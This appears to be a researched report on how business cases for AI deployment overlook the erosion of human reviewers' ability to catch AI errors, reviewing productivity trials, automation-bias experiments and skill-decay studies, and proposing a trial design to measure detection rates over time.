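# Counting the loss of human error-checking in the economic case for AI deployment

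## What oversight erosion is and where it enters an economic case

Oversight erosion is a decline over time in people's ability to notice and correct an AI system's errors, caused by working with the system. Psychologists have studied for decades how people supervise automatic machinery, and economists have standard methods for deciding whether a new tool is worth its price. Business cases for AI seldom combine this research with these methods. They count the hours the tool saves and treat the skill of the people who check its work as fixed.

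In a hypothetical insurance claims office, staff used to spend half an hour on each claim, reading the file, checking it against the policy, working out the payment and writing the decision. Now an AI system drafts the decision, and a member of staff takes twelve minutes to read the draft and approve or correct it. The office handles 100,000 claims a year, so it saves 30,000 hours, worth £1.2 million at £40 an hour. The tool costs £300,000, so the proposal to the board shows a gain of £900,000 a year.

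Some of the drafts will be wrong, and the sum doesn't count the harm they cause. Reviewers are there to catch these errors, and the detection rate is the share of errors of a stated kind that a reviewer catches before they do harm. A more careful proposal would subtract a missed-error cost, which is the number of claims handled, times the AI's error rate, times the share of errors missed, times the average harm per missed error. Suppose that 3% of drafts are wrong and that a trial in the tool's first month finds reviewers catching 90% of those. About 300 bad decisions a year still go out. The analyst then assumes the same 90% for every later year, usually without saying so. If the detection rate falls to 80%, the number of bad decisions rises to about 600 a year. The ten-point fall doubles the harm because the share of errors missed rises from 10% to 20%.

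The assumption can also be wrong without increasing the number of missed errors. If a new version of the tool halves the error rate while the share of errors missed doubles, the office is back at 300 missed errors.

### The vocabulary of the accounts

The office's calculation is a simplified cost-benefit analysis. A full analysis lists the gains and losses from a decision for everyone it affects, expresses them in money, and compares them with what would have happened otherwise. That comparison matters here because the claims staff made mistakes before they had the tool.

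Gains and losses fall in different years, so analysts discount them: they shrink a future sum by a fixed rate for each year of delay, because money in hand today can earn a return in the meantime. At 5% a year, £100,000 of harm in year ten counts as about £61,000 now. The net present value is the total of all the discounted gains minus all the discounted losses:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate. A positive figure favours going ahead.

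An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the decision. When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant loses the money, and the loss doesn't appear in the insurer's accounts unless the claimant appeals. This affects whether anyone pays to maintain reviewers' skills. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) modelled an organisation choosing how much checking skill to maintain. The modelled organisation invests nothing until it bears more than some minimum share of the harm. Gan and Gan also observe that standard cost-benefit analysis of automation leaves out the cost of eroding expertise.

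### Four routes to a lower detection rate

Gan and Gan point out that a reviewer who defers to the tool has a different problem from one who no longer follows the work or one whose competence has faded. A newcomer who never learned the job has another problem. These problems start at different times and cost different amounts to fix, so a single allowance for "skill loss" will misstate most of them.

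Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output and to miss what it fails to flag. It sets in quickly. The 2026 clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Ten mammograms are too few for readers to lose their skill, so they still had it but did not use it. Training seems a poor remedy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental research, found the bias in novices and experts alike and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. The full effect therefore belongs in the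 first year of the accounts. A first-month trial can detect it if the trial includes wrong drafts and counts how many are accepted.

A reviewer can also keep every skill but lose situation awareness, the human-factors term for knowing the current state of whatever one is supervising. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, and cites research in which developers grew "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. This loss can arise within one shift, but recovery is fairly quick where the work can wait. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process before taking over. An analyst can estimate the annual cost by multiplying the number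 of takeovers by the cost of the delay and mistakes while the reviewer catches up. This cost may be almost nothing for self-contained insurance claims, but it could be the largest item for an agent that has been rewriting software all night.

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum essay, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and argues that this kind of competence "quietly depreciates". The essay does not estimate how fast this happens. The best general figures come from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Without practice, people lost half of their initial accuracy gains after about 6.5 months and half of their speed gains after about 13 months.

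Those figures fit a claims reviewer only loosely. Reviewers still read claims all day, so they keep using some of their knowledge and it may fade more slowly. But checking is mental work, and earlier research cited by Gan and Gan found that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. Practice can restore lost skill, but a short refresher may not be enough. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, cites research on military tasks in which simple exercises often failed to restore procedural knowledge. The accounts should therefore treat the skill as a stock that shrinks each period. The retention rate is the share that survives from one period to the next without new practice or training. The organisation pays either for the practice that replenishes the stock or for the extra missed errors.

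Failure to acquire skill means a beginner never gains an ability because the AI did the work that would have taught it. Clinical writers call this "never-skilling" and distinguish it from "deskilling", the loss of an ability already held. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds "mis-skilling", in which a clinician learns the AI's mistakes as sound practice. A single session can leave a gap in skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 developers complete two short tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, half with an AI assistant and half without. The assisted group scored 17% lower on a later quiz about the library and was not significantly faster at the tasks.

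This cost appears late. An office with experienced seniors can go for years without noticing that its juniors could not replace them. By then a refresher course is useless because the juniors never learned the skills, so the office has to pay for the full original training. Discounting shrinks a cost that far off, and a proposal that stops at year three omits it.

Assistance does not always have this effect. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every participant and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The groups that asked the assistant for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% to 86% on the quiz, while the groups that relied on it to write or fix the code averaged 24% to 39%. Participants chose how to work, so some of that gap may reflect differences that already existed between them. An interviewee quoted in a 2026 news feature in JMIR, a family of medical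 journals, sees the same split, saying that AI that substitutes for mental effort deskills people, while AI that demands effort shows early signs of raising their skill. An analyst therefore has no more reason to assume that error detection declines than to assume that it stays constant.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Most later work on the subject starts from her five-page 1983 paper.

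The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable. This designer will automate as much as possible and leave operators the tasks that proved too hard to automate. Those tasks can be arbitrary, but they generally include checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

Taking over a process requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings it to a new level smoothly and in few moves, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also take over when something has probably gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

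Knowledge also fades without use. People readily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which later generations of operators would not have.

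Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can copy out readings without taking them in. Bainbridge also called checking the computer's decisions an impossible task. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, so the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make those decisions, it is hard to see how it could tell good ones from bad.

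Finally, she argues that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. The claims office will tend to spend less on training as its tool improves, because practice will look less necessary.

Bainbridge relied on other people's studies and did not measure the decline herself, and some of her points apply to office work better than others. A claims reviewer has a new document to read every twelve minutes, so the half-hour limit on watching a quiet dial hardly applies. But a reviewer's unused knowledge still fades, and it is still hard for the reviewer to judge a system that is usually better at the task.

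### Why the loss stays out of sight

While the tool is running and mostly right, the office's decisions go out quickly and most are correct, even if its reviewers have become worse at catching errors. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) argues that programmers who use AI in place of practice can produce the same assisted work as those who use it to support practice, but differ in the skill they acquire. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people in which AI help raised performance in the short term, but people did significantly worse and were more likely to give up without it. A manager who looked only at the assisted work would have missed these effects.

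The weakness appears when the tool is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with computerised alerts, found that correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. While the tool is usually right, an office that tracks only its average error rate will mostly see the benefit.

Oversight erosion also shows when the AI is unavailable. Few workplaces have a reason to record unaided performance, which is how well a person does or checks the task without the AI. One colonoscopy study did measure it, and found that doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI came into routine use. "Deskilling—and any fallout it creates—will be visible only in hindsight," the researcher Jacob Sherson says in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*.

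A better automated checker, a tool that inspects work for errors alongside human reviewers, can hide a greater loss of human skill. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with the most informative checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, against 86.8% with the least informative one. When the checker first fails, the figures fall to 21.5% and 75.0%, because the organisation with the better checker had stopped paying for routine practice. These numbers come from a model, not a real workforce, and the gap narrows to 6 points within ten periods as the organisation rebuilds its skill. The managers in the model foresee the loss and accept it because the better checker lowers their expected costs overall. Losing some skill may therefore be a reasonable choice, but an organisation can only know that if it includes the loss in its calculation.

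Economic cases for AI deployment seldom include oversight erosion at present. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers of AI agents largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and Shen and Tamkin note that most studies of AI assistance look at the end product. Researchers rarely go on to test the person who did the checking. An analyst at the insurance company would struggle to put a price on a fall in the detection rate that nobody there has measured.

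## What AI productivity studies measure, and why they stop there

An analyst who needs a figure for the time an AI tool saves can usually take one from a published trial. These trials mostly measured how long people took or how much they produced while the tool was running.

### The older trials

Much of the early evidence comes from short, self-contained tasks. In an online experiment published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks typical of their occupations. Everyone did the first without AI, and half could use ChatGPT for the second. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, and graders scored the writing 18% higher. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which 95 developers each wrote a small web server. Those who had GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests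 code as the programmer types, finished 55.8% faster.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed customer-support agents at a large American software company for months. The company gave agents a chat assistant built on GPT-3, an early language model, that suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could edit or ignore. The company could train only a few agents at a time, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who already had the assistant with agents who did not. Of the 5,172 agents in the data, 1,636 used it. The assistant raised the number of customer problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%. The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%. The most skilled fifth had no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction scores fell slightly.

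Agents also followed more of the suggestions over time. The most skilled agents increased their use as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their chats had slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some agents may have relied on the assistant too much. Resolution rates can be a sign of such a problem, but they don't measure how many wrong suggestions an agent accepted.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave Copilot to a random group first. The others waited eight months at Microsoft and five at Accenture, but at the manufacturer some teams got it only six weeks before others. The main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review.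 Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more of them a week. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

A 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found instead that AI slowed developers down. Sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. In a later update, METR (2026) reported that tasks in this trial took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

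*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual gain across the wider literature at 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. It also reports that more than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. All these figures describe tools that newer ones have since overtaken, so a proposal written in late 2026 should treat them as historical rather than current.

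### Estimates from 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers saved 4%, with an interval that also included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits that explanation, with an estimated speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

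METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. An organisation could use this figure to decide whether to upgrade, but the study didn't measure how well the same people would work without a model.

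The largest current estimates track software further, through to its release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents saved 180% more code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more versions for people to use. The researchers attribute these smaller increases to stages that still depend on people, such as review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well and extra code is worth little until someone has worked on it.

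*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar pattern in the records of 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The amount of finished work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

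Measuring how much code reviewers send back comes closer to measuring oversight than timing tasks does, but it doesn't show what share of errors they catch. Reviewers might send back more code because it contains more errors or because they have become stricter, and distinguishing the two requires knowing how many errors the code contained.

Customer service offers an easy partial measure of errors, because customers who get a bad answer often come back. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, tracked these repeat contacts. In one of the study's five groups of agents, AI use slowed responses by about 9% and raised repeat contacts within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points. Contacts over the following three days did not change detectably. The study therefore includes a kind of failure that would be recorded as success in a count of closed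 chats.

### What the reviews counted

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 estimates from 14 studies of programmers. It used Hedges' g, the difference between the average results with and without AI, divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. The overall effect was 0.33 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58.

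The average combines very different effects across settings, with 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in enterprises and 0.01 in open-source projects. The last two were not significantly different from zero. The effect was also smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias, 0.08 against 0.50, though that difference was not significant. A business case that bases its saving on a laboratory trial will therefore probably overstate it, even before missed errors are counted.

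Nine of the 14 studies supplied task times, four supplied counts of saved code changes and one supplied lines of code. Maier and colleagues took one outcome from each study, so the original researchers may have recorded others. But the pooled productivity figure includes no measure of defects.

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity or something related to it across 45 papers on AI coding assistants. A typical study used about five. Together, the papers used these measures 418 times, including 84 uses for time, 43 for code quality and 12 for security.

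Not all of the 55 uses for quality and security, about 13% of the total, concern later harm. Code quality includes readability and complexity, which a researcher can score the same day, and only some of the measures count bugs or issues. None of the review's 20 categories is devoted to unaided performance. The closest measure it names is a self-report, which Wittig and colleagues label "Ability to identify issues found by AI alone".

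Self-reported results were also positive more often than objective measures, at 71% compared with 55% in the papers that set out to study productivity. The few results on code quality do not show general harm, and more were positive than negative. Three of the 16 were negative, with two papers reporting more bugs and issues and a third reporting more revisions.

### Reasons that researchers have documented

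Most studies end too soon to observe skill decay. Wittig and colleagues classed 34 of their 45 papers as one-shot studies and six as long-term. An earlier review of 37 studies, *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2025), also found a lack of research over long periods or on whole teams. A trial registered in August 2026, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett, 2026), is also short. It runs on a single day, with fourteen programming tasks in two blocks of three and a half hours.

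Researchers can observe automation bias in a day, but skill decay takes months. In Microsoft's eight-month trial, only 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Take-up reached 42.5% after reminders in February 2023, and the trial ended in April, so many participants had used the tool for only a couple of months.

The Microsoft trial also shows how hard it is to keep a comparison group away from AI. It ended early because developers in that group had heard about AI coding tools and were asking for access. METR had the same problem three years later. Between 30% and 50% of its developers said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to their reluctance. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter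 with a similar developer from a year earlier, because many current non-adopters might be using AI privately.

This doesn't prove that the developers had lost skill, since people can dislike working without a tool and still work well without it. But if few developers will work without AI for long, researchers will struggle to learn how a year of using it affects them.

Another reason is that researchers score the work while the AI is still helping. The difference this makes is clearest in education, where Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies of people learning to program. When students could use AI in the exam, those who had learned with it did much better than those who had not, with an effect of 0.76. When nobody could use it, the effect was −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Students in seven of the ten studies took the exam without AI, so testing people without the tool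 is feasible. On average, these students neither gained nor lost from learning with AI, but an assisted exam would have shown a large benefit.

Many workplaces also lack records of work quality. The call-centre researchers had chat times for every agent, but the subcontractors who employed many of them did not consistently record whether problems were resolved. In the three Copilot trials, only Microsoft supplied measures of code quality. Demirer and colleagues had to infer software quality from ratings and downloads.

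The extra work may fall on someone whose time the study does not count. Chen and Stratton could see the heavier load on code reviewers because they had records from the whole production process. A trial that timed only the people writing the code would have counted the time they saved but missed the extra hours reviewers spent.

### Reasons that remain inference

Errors are often rare, which makes a change in the detection rate expensive to measure. In the claims office described earlier, 3% of the AI's drafts are wrong. Suppose researchers want to notice a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 80%. They need roughly this many errors in each of two rounds of measurement:

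n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. To find 196 errors at a rate of 3%, experts would have to rework about 6,500 claims. At half an hour per claim and £40 an hour, one round costs about £130,000 and two cost about £260,000, close to the tool's annual price of £300,000. The claims software already records how long each review takes, so measuring the time saved costs almost nothing. Researchers seldom give cost as their reason for leaving out error detection, but it is a likely reason given these figures.

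Errors can also take a long time to surface. A claimant may appeal months after a wrong refusal, and a fault in software may do no harm until someone changes a neighbouring part. If the person harmed belongs to another organisation, the employer running the trial may have no record of the harm. Chen and Stratton documented a burden moving between colleagues. Researchers may plausibly miss harm to outsiders for the same reason, but that is an inference beyond what Chen and Stratton documented.

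Rapid changes in the tools probably discourage long studies too. The three company trials used the autocomplete version of Copilot from 2022 and 2023. By the time the 2025 version of the paper appeared, developers were handing whole tasks to agents. A researcher planning a two-year study can expect readers to dismiss the tool as obsolete when the results arrive. This objection is weaker for a study of skill than for a study of speed, because a new version of the tool does not restore an ability that a reviewer has lost.

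Sponsors have reasons to prefer quick answers. The companies in Cui and colleagues ran their trials to decide whether and how widely to adopt Copilot, and measuring output over a few months can help them decide. Two of the paper's six authors worked at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells Copilot. A supplier has little commercial reason to pay for a study of how its product affects customers' skills. But commercial ties do not always produce flattering results. Demirer and colleagues used Microsoft's internal data and found that most of the gain in coding disappeared before release.

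The evidence for publishers' influence is weaker still. Maier and colleagues found a lopsided pattern in the productivity results that can arise when unfavourable studies go unpublished, but a standard correction identified no missing studies. Wittig and colleagues detected no difference between what peer-reviewed papers measured and what preprints and industry reports did, although we would expect a difference if journals were steering researchers away from measuring skill. These checks cannot rule out that researchers share a habit of never planning to measure it.

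### What happened when the call-centre assistant failed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a way to observe customer service agents working without the AI. The chat assistant they studied sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours, and its supplier kept records of the largest outages. The assistant offered no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats on an ordinary day. On the morning of 10 September 2020, that share rose to almost 100% because an engineer had crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could carry. The agents had no warning and had to answer customers themselves.

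During outages, agents' chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the AI assistant, which suggests they had not merely been relying on it. Agents who lost the assistant three months after getting it were much faster than before, but those who lost it after one month were not. Agents who had followed many of the suggestions from the start showed a large gain, while those who had usually ignored them showed none. The researchers conclude that agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

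This is good evidence that working with AI can teach people something they retain when it is switched off. The assistant showed the habits of the company's best agents to people who were often new to the job. An analyst assessing a similar tool for a similarly inexperienced workforce should allow for an improvement in unaided performance.

The size of the improvement is less certain because outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. Chats were about 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, and the reduction was even larger during outages. Learning alone would not explain why agents were faster without help than with it, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that customers may have brought different problems during the outages.

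The outage figures also measure only speed. The researchers could not tell whether an individual chat had resolved the customer's problem, so a quick wrong answer counts as an improvement. During the outages the agents answered customers themselves, and nobody tested whether they had become better or worse at spotting a bad suggestion once the assistant came back.

### The Swedish mammography trial

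Few large trials wait for late errors to appear, but one trial of breast screening did. About 106,000 Swedish women took part. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, as was standard. For the other half, AI software marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that two radiologists read those with the highest risk and one read the rest.

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screening appointments, for example after a woman develops symptoms. Some were missed at screening and others grew afterwards, so not every one is a reader's mistake, but a careless reading method should produce more of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Screening with AI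 caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to the medical news site ecancer in January 2026.

This is much better evidence for an economic case than a time saving alone. The same trial measured both the labour saved and the cancers missed, and radiologists missed fewer cancers while doing less reading. A hospital could put both figures into its accounts.

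The figures compare two ways of running a screening service, so they don't show whether the radiologists' own ability changed. To measure that, the researchers would have had to take the software away from radiologists who had been using it and compare their results with their earlier ones. The results for women screened without AI don't measure it either. If the same radiologists read scans for both groups, any loss of skill would have lowered the results in both and would not have appeared as a difference between them. If different radiologists read for each group, nobody observed the AI users working without it. The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier did compare doctors' unaided results before and after AI arrived, so the measurement is possible in medicine.

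### Questions to put to a productivity study

An analyst who wants to use a published figure can learn most of what matters from these questions:

- Which version of the tool did people use, and in what year?
- Were the participants doing their normal jobs, or a task that the researchers had set?
- How long had a typical participant been using the tool at the last measurement? The length of the trial can be misleading if people signed up late.
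- When did the researchers count a piece of work as finished? A claim might be finished when someone approves it, or when the time for an appeal has passed.
- Did the tasks include some that the AI gets wrong, as an experiment with management consultants using GPT-4 did?
- Did the researchers know how many errors the AI's output contained, and count how many people caught?
- Did anyone work without the AI after a period of using it, and did the researchers score accuracy as well as speed?
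- Whose hours did they count? Reviewers, supervisors and complaints staff may be doing part of the work.
- Was the comparison group using AI privately, and which people or tasks dropped out?
- Who paid for the study, and did the researchers publish their list of outcomes before they began?

A study that covers errors and unaided work poorly can still provide a sound estimate of time saved, but the analyst then needs separate evidence for the detection rate.

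### A trial that would measure the loss

A suitable trial is easiest to picture in insurance. At twelve minutes a claim, the office in the example needs only about a dozen full-time reviewers, too few for a convincing trial, so several insurers would have to contribute offices. With twenty offices, researchers could give the tool to ten chosen at random and ask the other ten to wait a year. Microsoft's developers lost patience within eight months, so researchers should pay the waiting offices and record any private use of AI. Once the waiting offices get the tool, researchers can still compare staff who have used it for two years with those who have used it for one.

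The researchers would test every reviewer before the tool is introduced, a month afterwards, and then every six months for at least two years. In one part of each test, reviewers would check AI drafts during their ordinary work, including some in which the researchers had planted errors. A supervisor would correct any planted errors the reviewers missed before the decision went out. In the other part, reviewers would handle a set of claims from the original files without AI.

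Using both parts lets the insurer tell the causes apart. If reviewers start accepting planted errors in the first month but do as well as ever without AI, the likely cause is automation bias. If both results decline over later rounds relative to the waiting offices, the reviewers' skill is probably decaying. If both hold steady or improve, the insurer has evidence for the constant detection rate that most proposals assume. People hired after the tool arrived may never have learned to settle a claim by themselves, so they need a separate comparison with new recruits in the waiting offices.

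Planting errors also removes most of the work of looking for them. By the earlier calculation, each measurement needs about 200 errors. Doubling that to 400 partly allows for colleagues in the same office tending to miss the same errors. Ten offices have about 120 reviewers, so each reviewer would see only three or four planted errors in a round.

The supplier will almost certainly update the tool during the trial, so the researchers should keep some drafts from the first version and mix them with drafts from the current one. Results on the old drafts show whether the reviewers have changed, and results on the new drafts show how many errors the insurer can expect to miss now.

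Studies should also follow a random sample of real claims for at least a year after each decision, recording appeals, complaints and corrections. Because some claimants never challenge a wrong refusal, experts who don't know which office handled each claim should re-examine part of the sample.

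## How many AI errors reviewers miss while the tool is running

The claims office took its 90% detection rate from a trial in the tool's first month. An organisation without such a trial has to use a figure from published experiments. In most of these, people detected a much smaller share of errors, even though they had not yet lost any skill.

### Omission and commission

A reviewer makes an error of omission by overlooking a problem the tool didn't flag, and an error of commission by following the tool's wrong advice. In the claims office, missing a policy exclusion that the draft never mentions is an error of omission, and approving a payment that the AI has added up wrongly is an error of commission. The office should estimate the two rates separately, because a reviewer can recheck a sum on the page but has to go back to the policy to find a missing exclusion.

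Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found both kinds of error in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Experts make them even after training. Teams make them too, so a second reviewer may miss what the first one missed. Alongside automation bias, the review discusses complacency, or poor monitoring of a tool. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not cure it. Reviewers who do well in a test without distractions may therefore do worse when they are busy.

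The World Economic Forum essay cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch the problem.

### Experiments with wrong answers

Some researchers make an AI give wrong answers on purpose, so they know how many errors there are to catch. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. Most participants could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

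In the main study, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time.

That 20% probably understates what a trained reviewer would catch. People chose when to open the chatbot, and may have opened it on the puzzles they couldn't solve. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and shows that when the chatbot was wrong, people lost about three in ten of the correct answers they would have reached alone. They would probably have given more than half of the wrong answers in that condition anyway.

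Participants with the chatbot were also more confident (77.0 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65.3 without it). Their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. A manager will therefore learn little about the detection rate by asking reviewers how well they are checking.

Shaw and Nave found that a 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles but barely changed how often they followed the AI's wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% for people with unlimited time). In another study, some participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group. The study cannot show whether the bonus or the feedback helped, because participants received both.

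Professionals doing familiar work also follow bad advice. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 staff at the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, people who used it completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, people with AI were 19% less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

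An analyst should check whether such a figure means per cent or percentage points. In the 2023 working paper, about 84% of consultants were right without AI, 70% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting. The average drop across the two GPT-4 groups was therefore about 19 percentage points, and the introduction to prompting did not prevent it.

The consultants were solving the problem with GPT-4's help, not reviewing a finished draft, so their result is not a detection rate. It also comes from a single task, which the researchers picked because the AI would fail at it. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and will fail at different tasks. People may well still struggle to tell which tasks those are, as the consultants did, since the failed task looked about as hard as the others.

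### Whether a better AI makes people less careful

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check an AI's work less when the AI is more accurate. He hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to judge 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they were told how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and the last 32 counted.

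Recruiters put in less effort with the better tool. Those with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, while those with the 85% AI spent about 20 seconds, roughly the same as recruiters without AI. The recruiters with the 85% AI also followed its advice more often.

The evidence that this made their decisions worse is weak. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, about 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On a second measure, which gave more credit for confident correct answers, the group with the weaker AI scored higher, but the difference was only borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that the recruiters' instructions gave different accuracy figures for the two tools and also described them in different words. They described the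 stronger tool as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some". Either the figures or the wording might explain how the recruiters behaved.

Dell'Acqua also offers a simple model of why attention might fall. A reviewer can always find the right answer by making an effort, but does so only when the chance that the AI is wrong is high enough to justify it. A more accurate AI produces more advice that looks nearly certain, so the reviewer checks less, and any errors in the unchecked advice go through. In the model, the combined decisions are perfect when the AI is useless, because the reviewer checks everything, and when the AI never errs, but they are worse in between.

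This reviewer is behaving sensibly, given how much effort checking takes and how much a correct decision matters to them. If most of the harm from an error falls on a claimant, the reviewer will check less than the claimant would want.

### Rare errors

People also miss a larger share of things that rarely appear, even when they are trying to find them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for a target object in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Some of those misses may have been hasty key presses, because most of the extra misses disappeared in a 2007 experiment when Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer.

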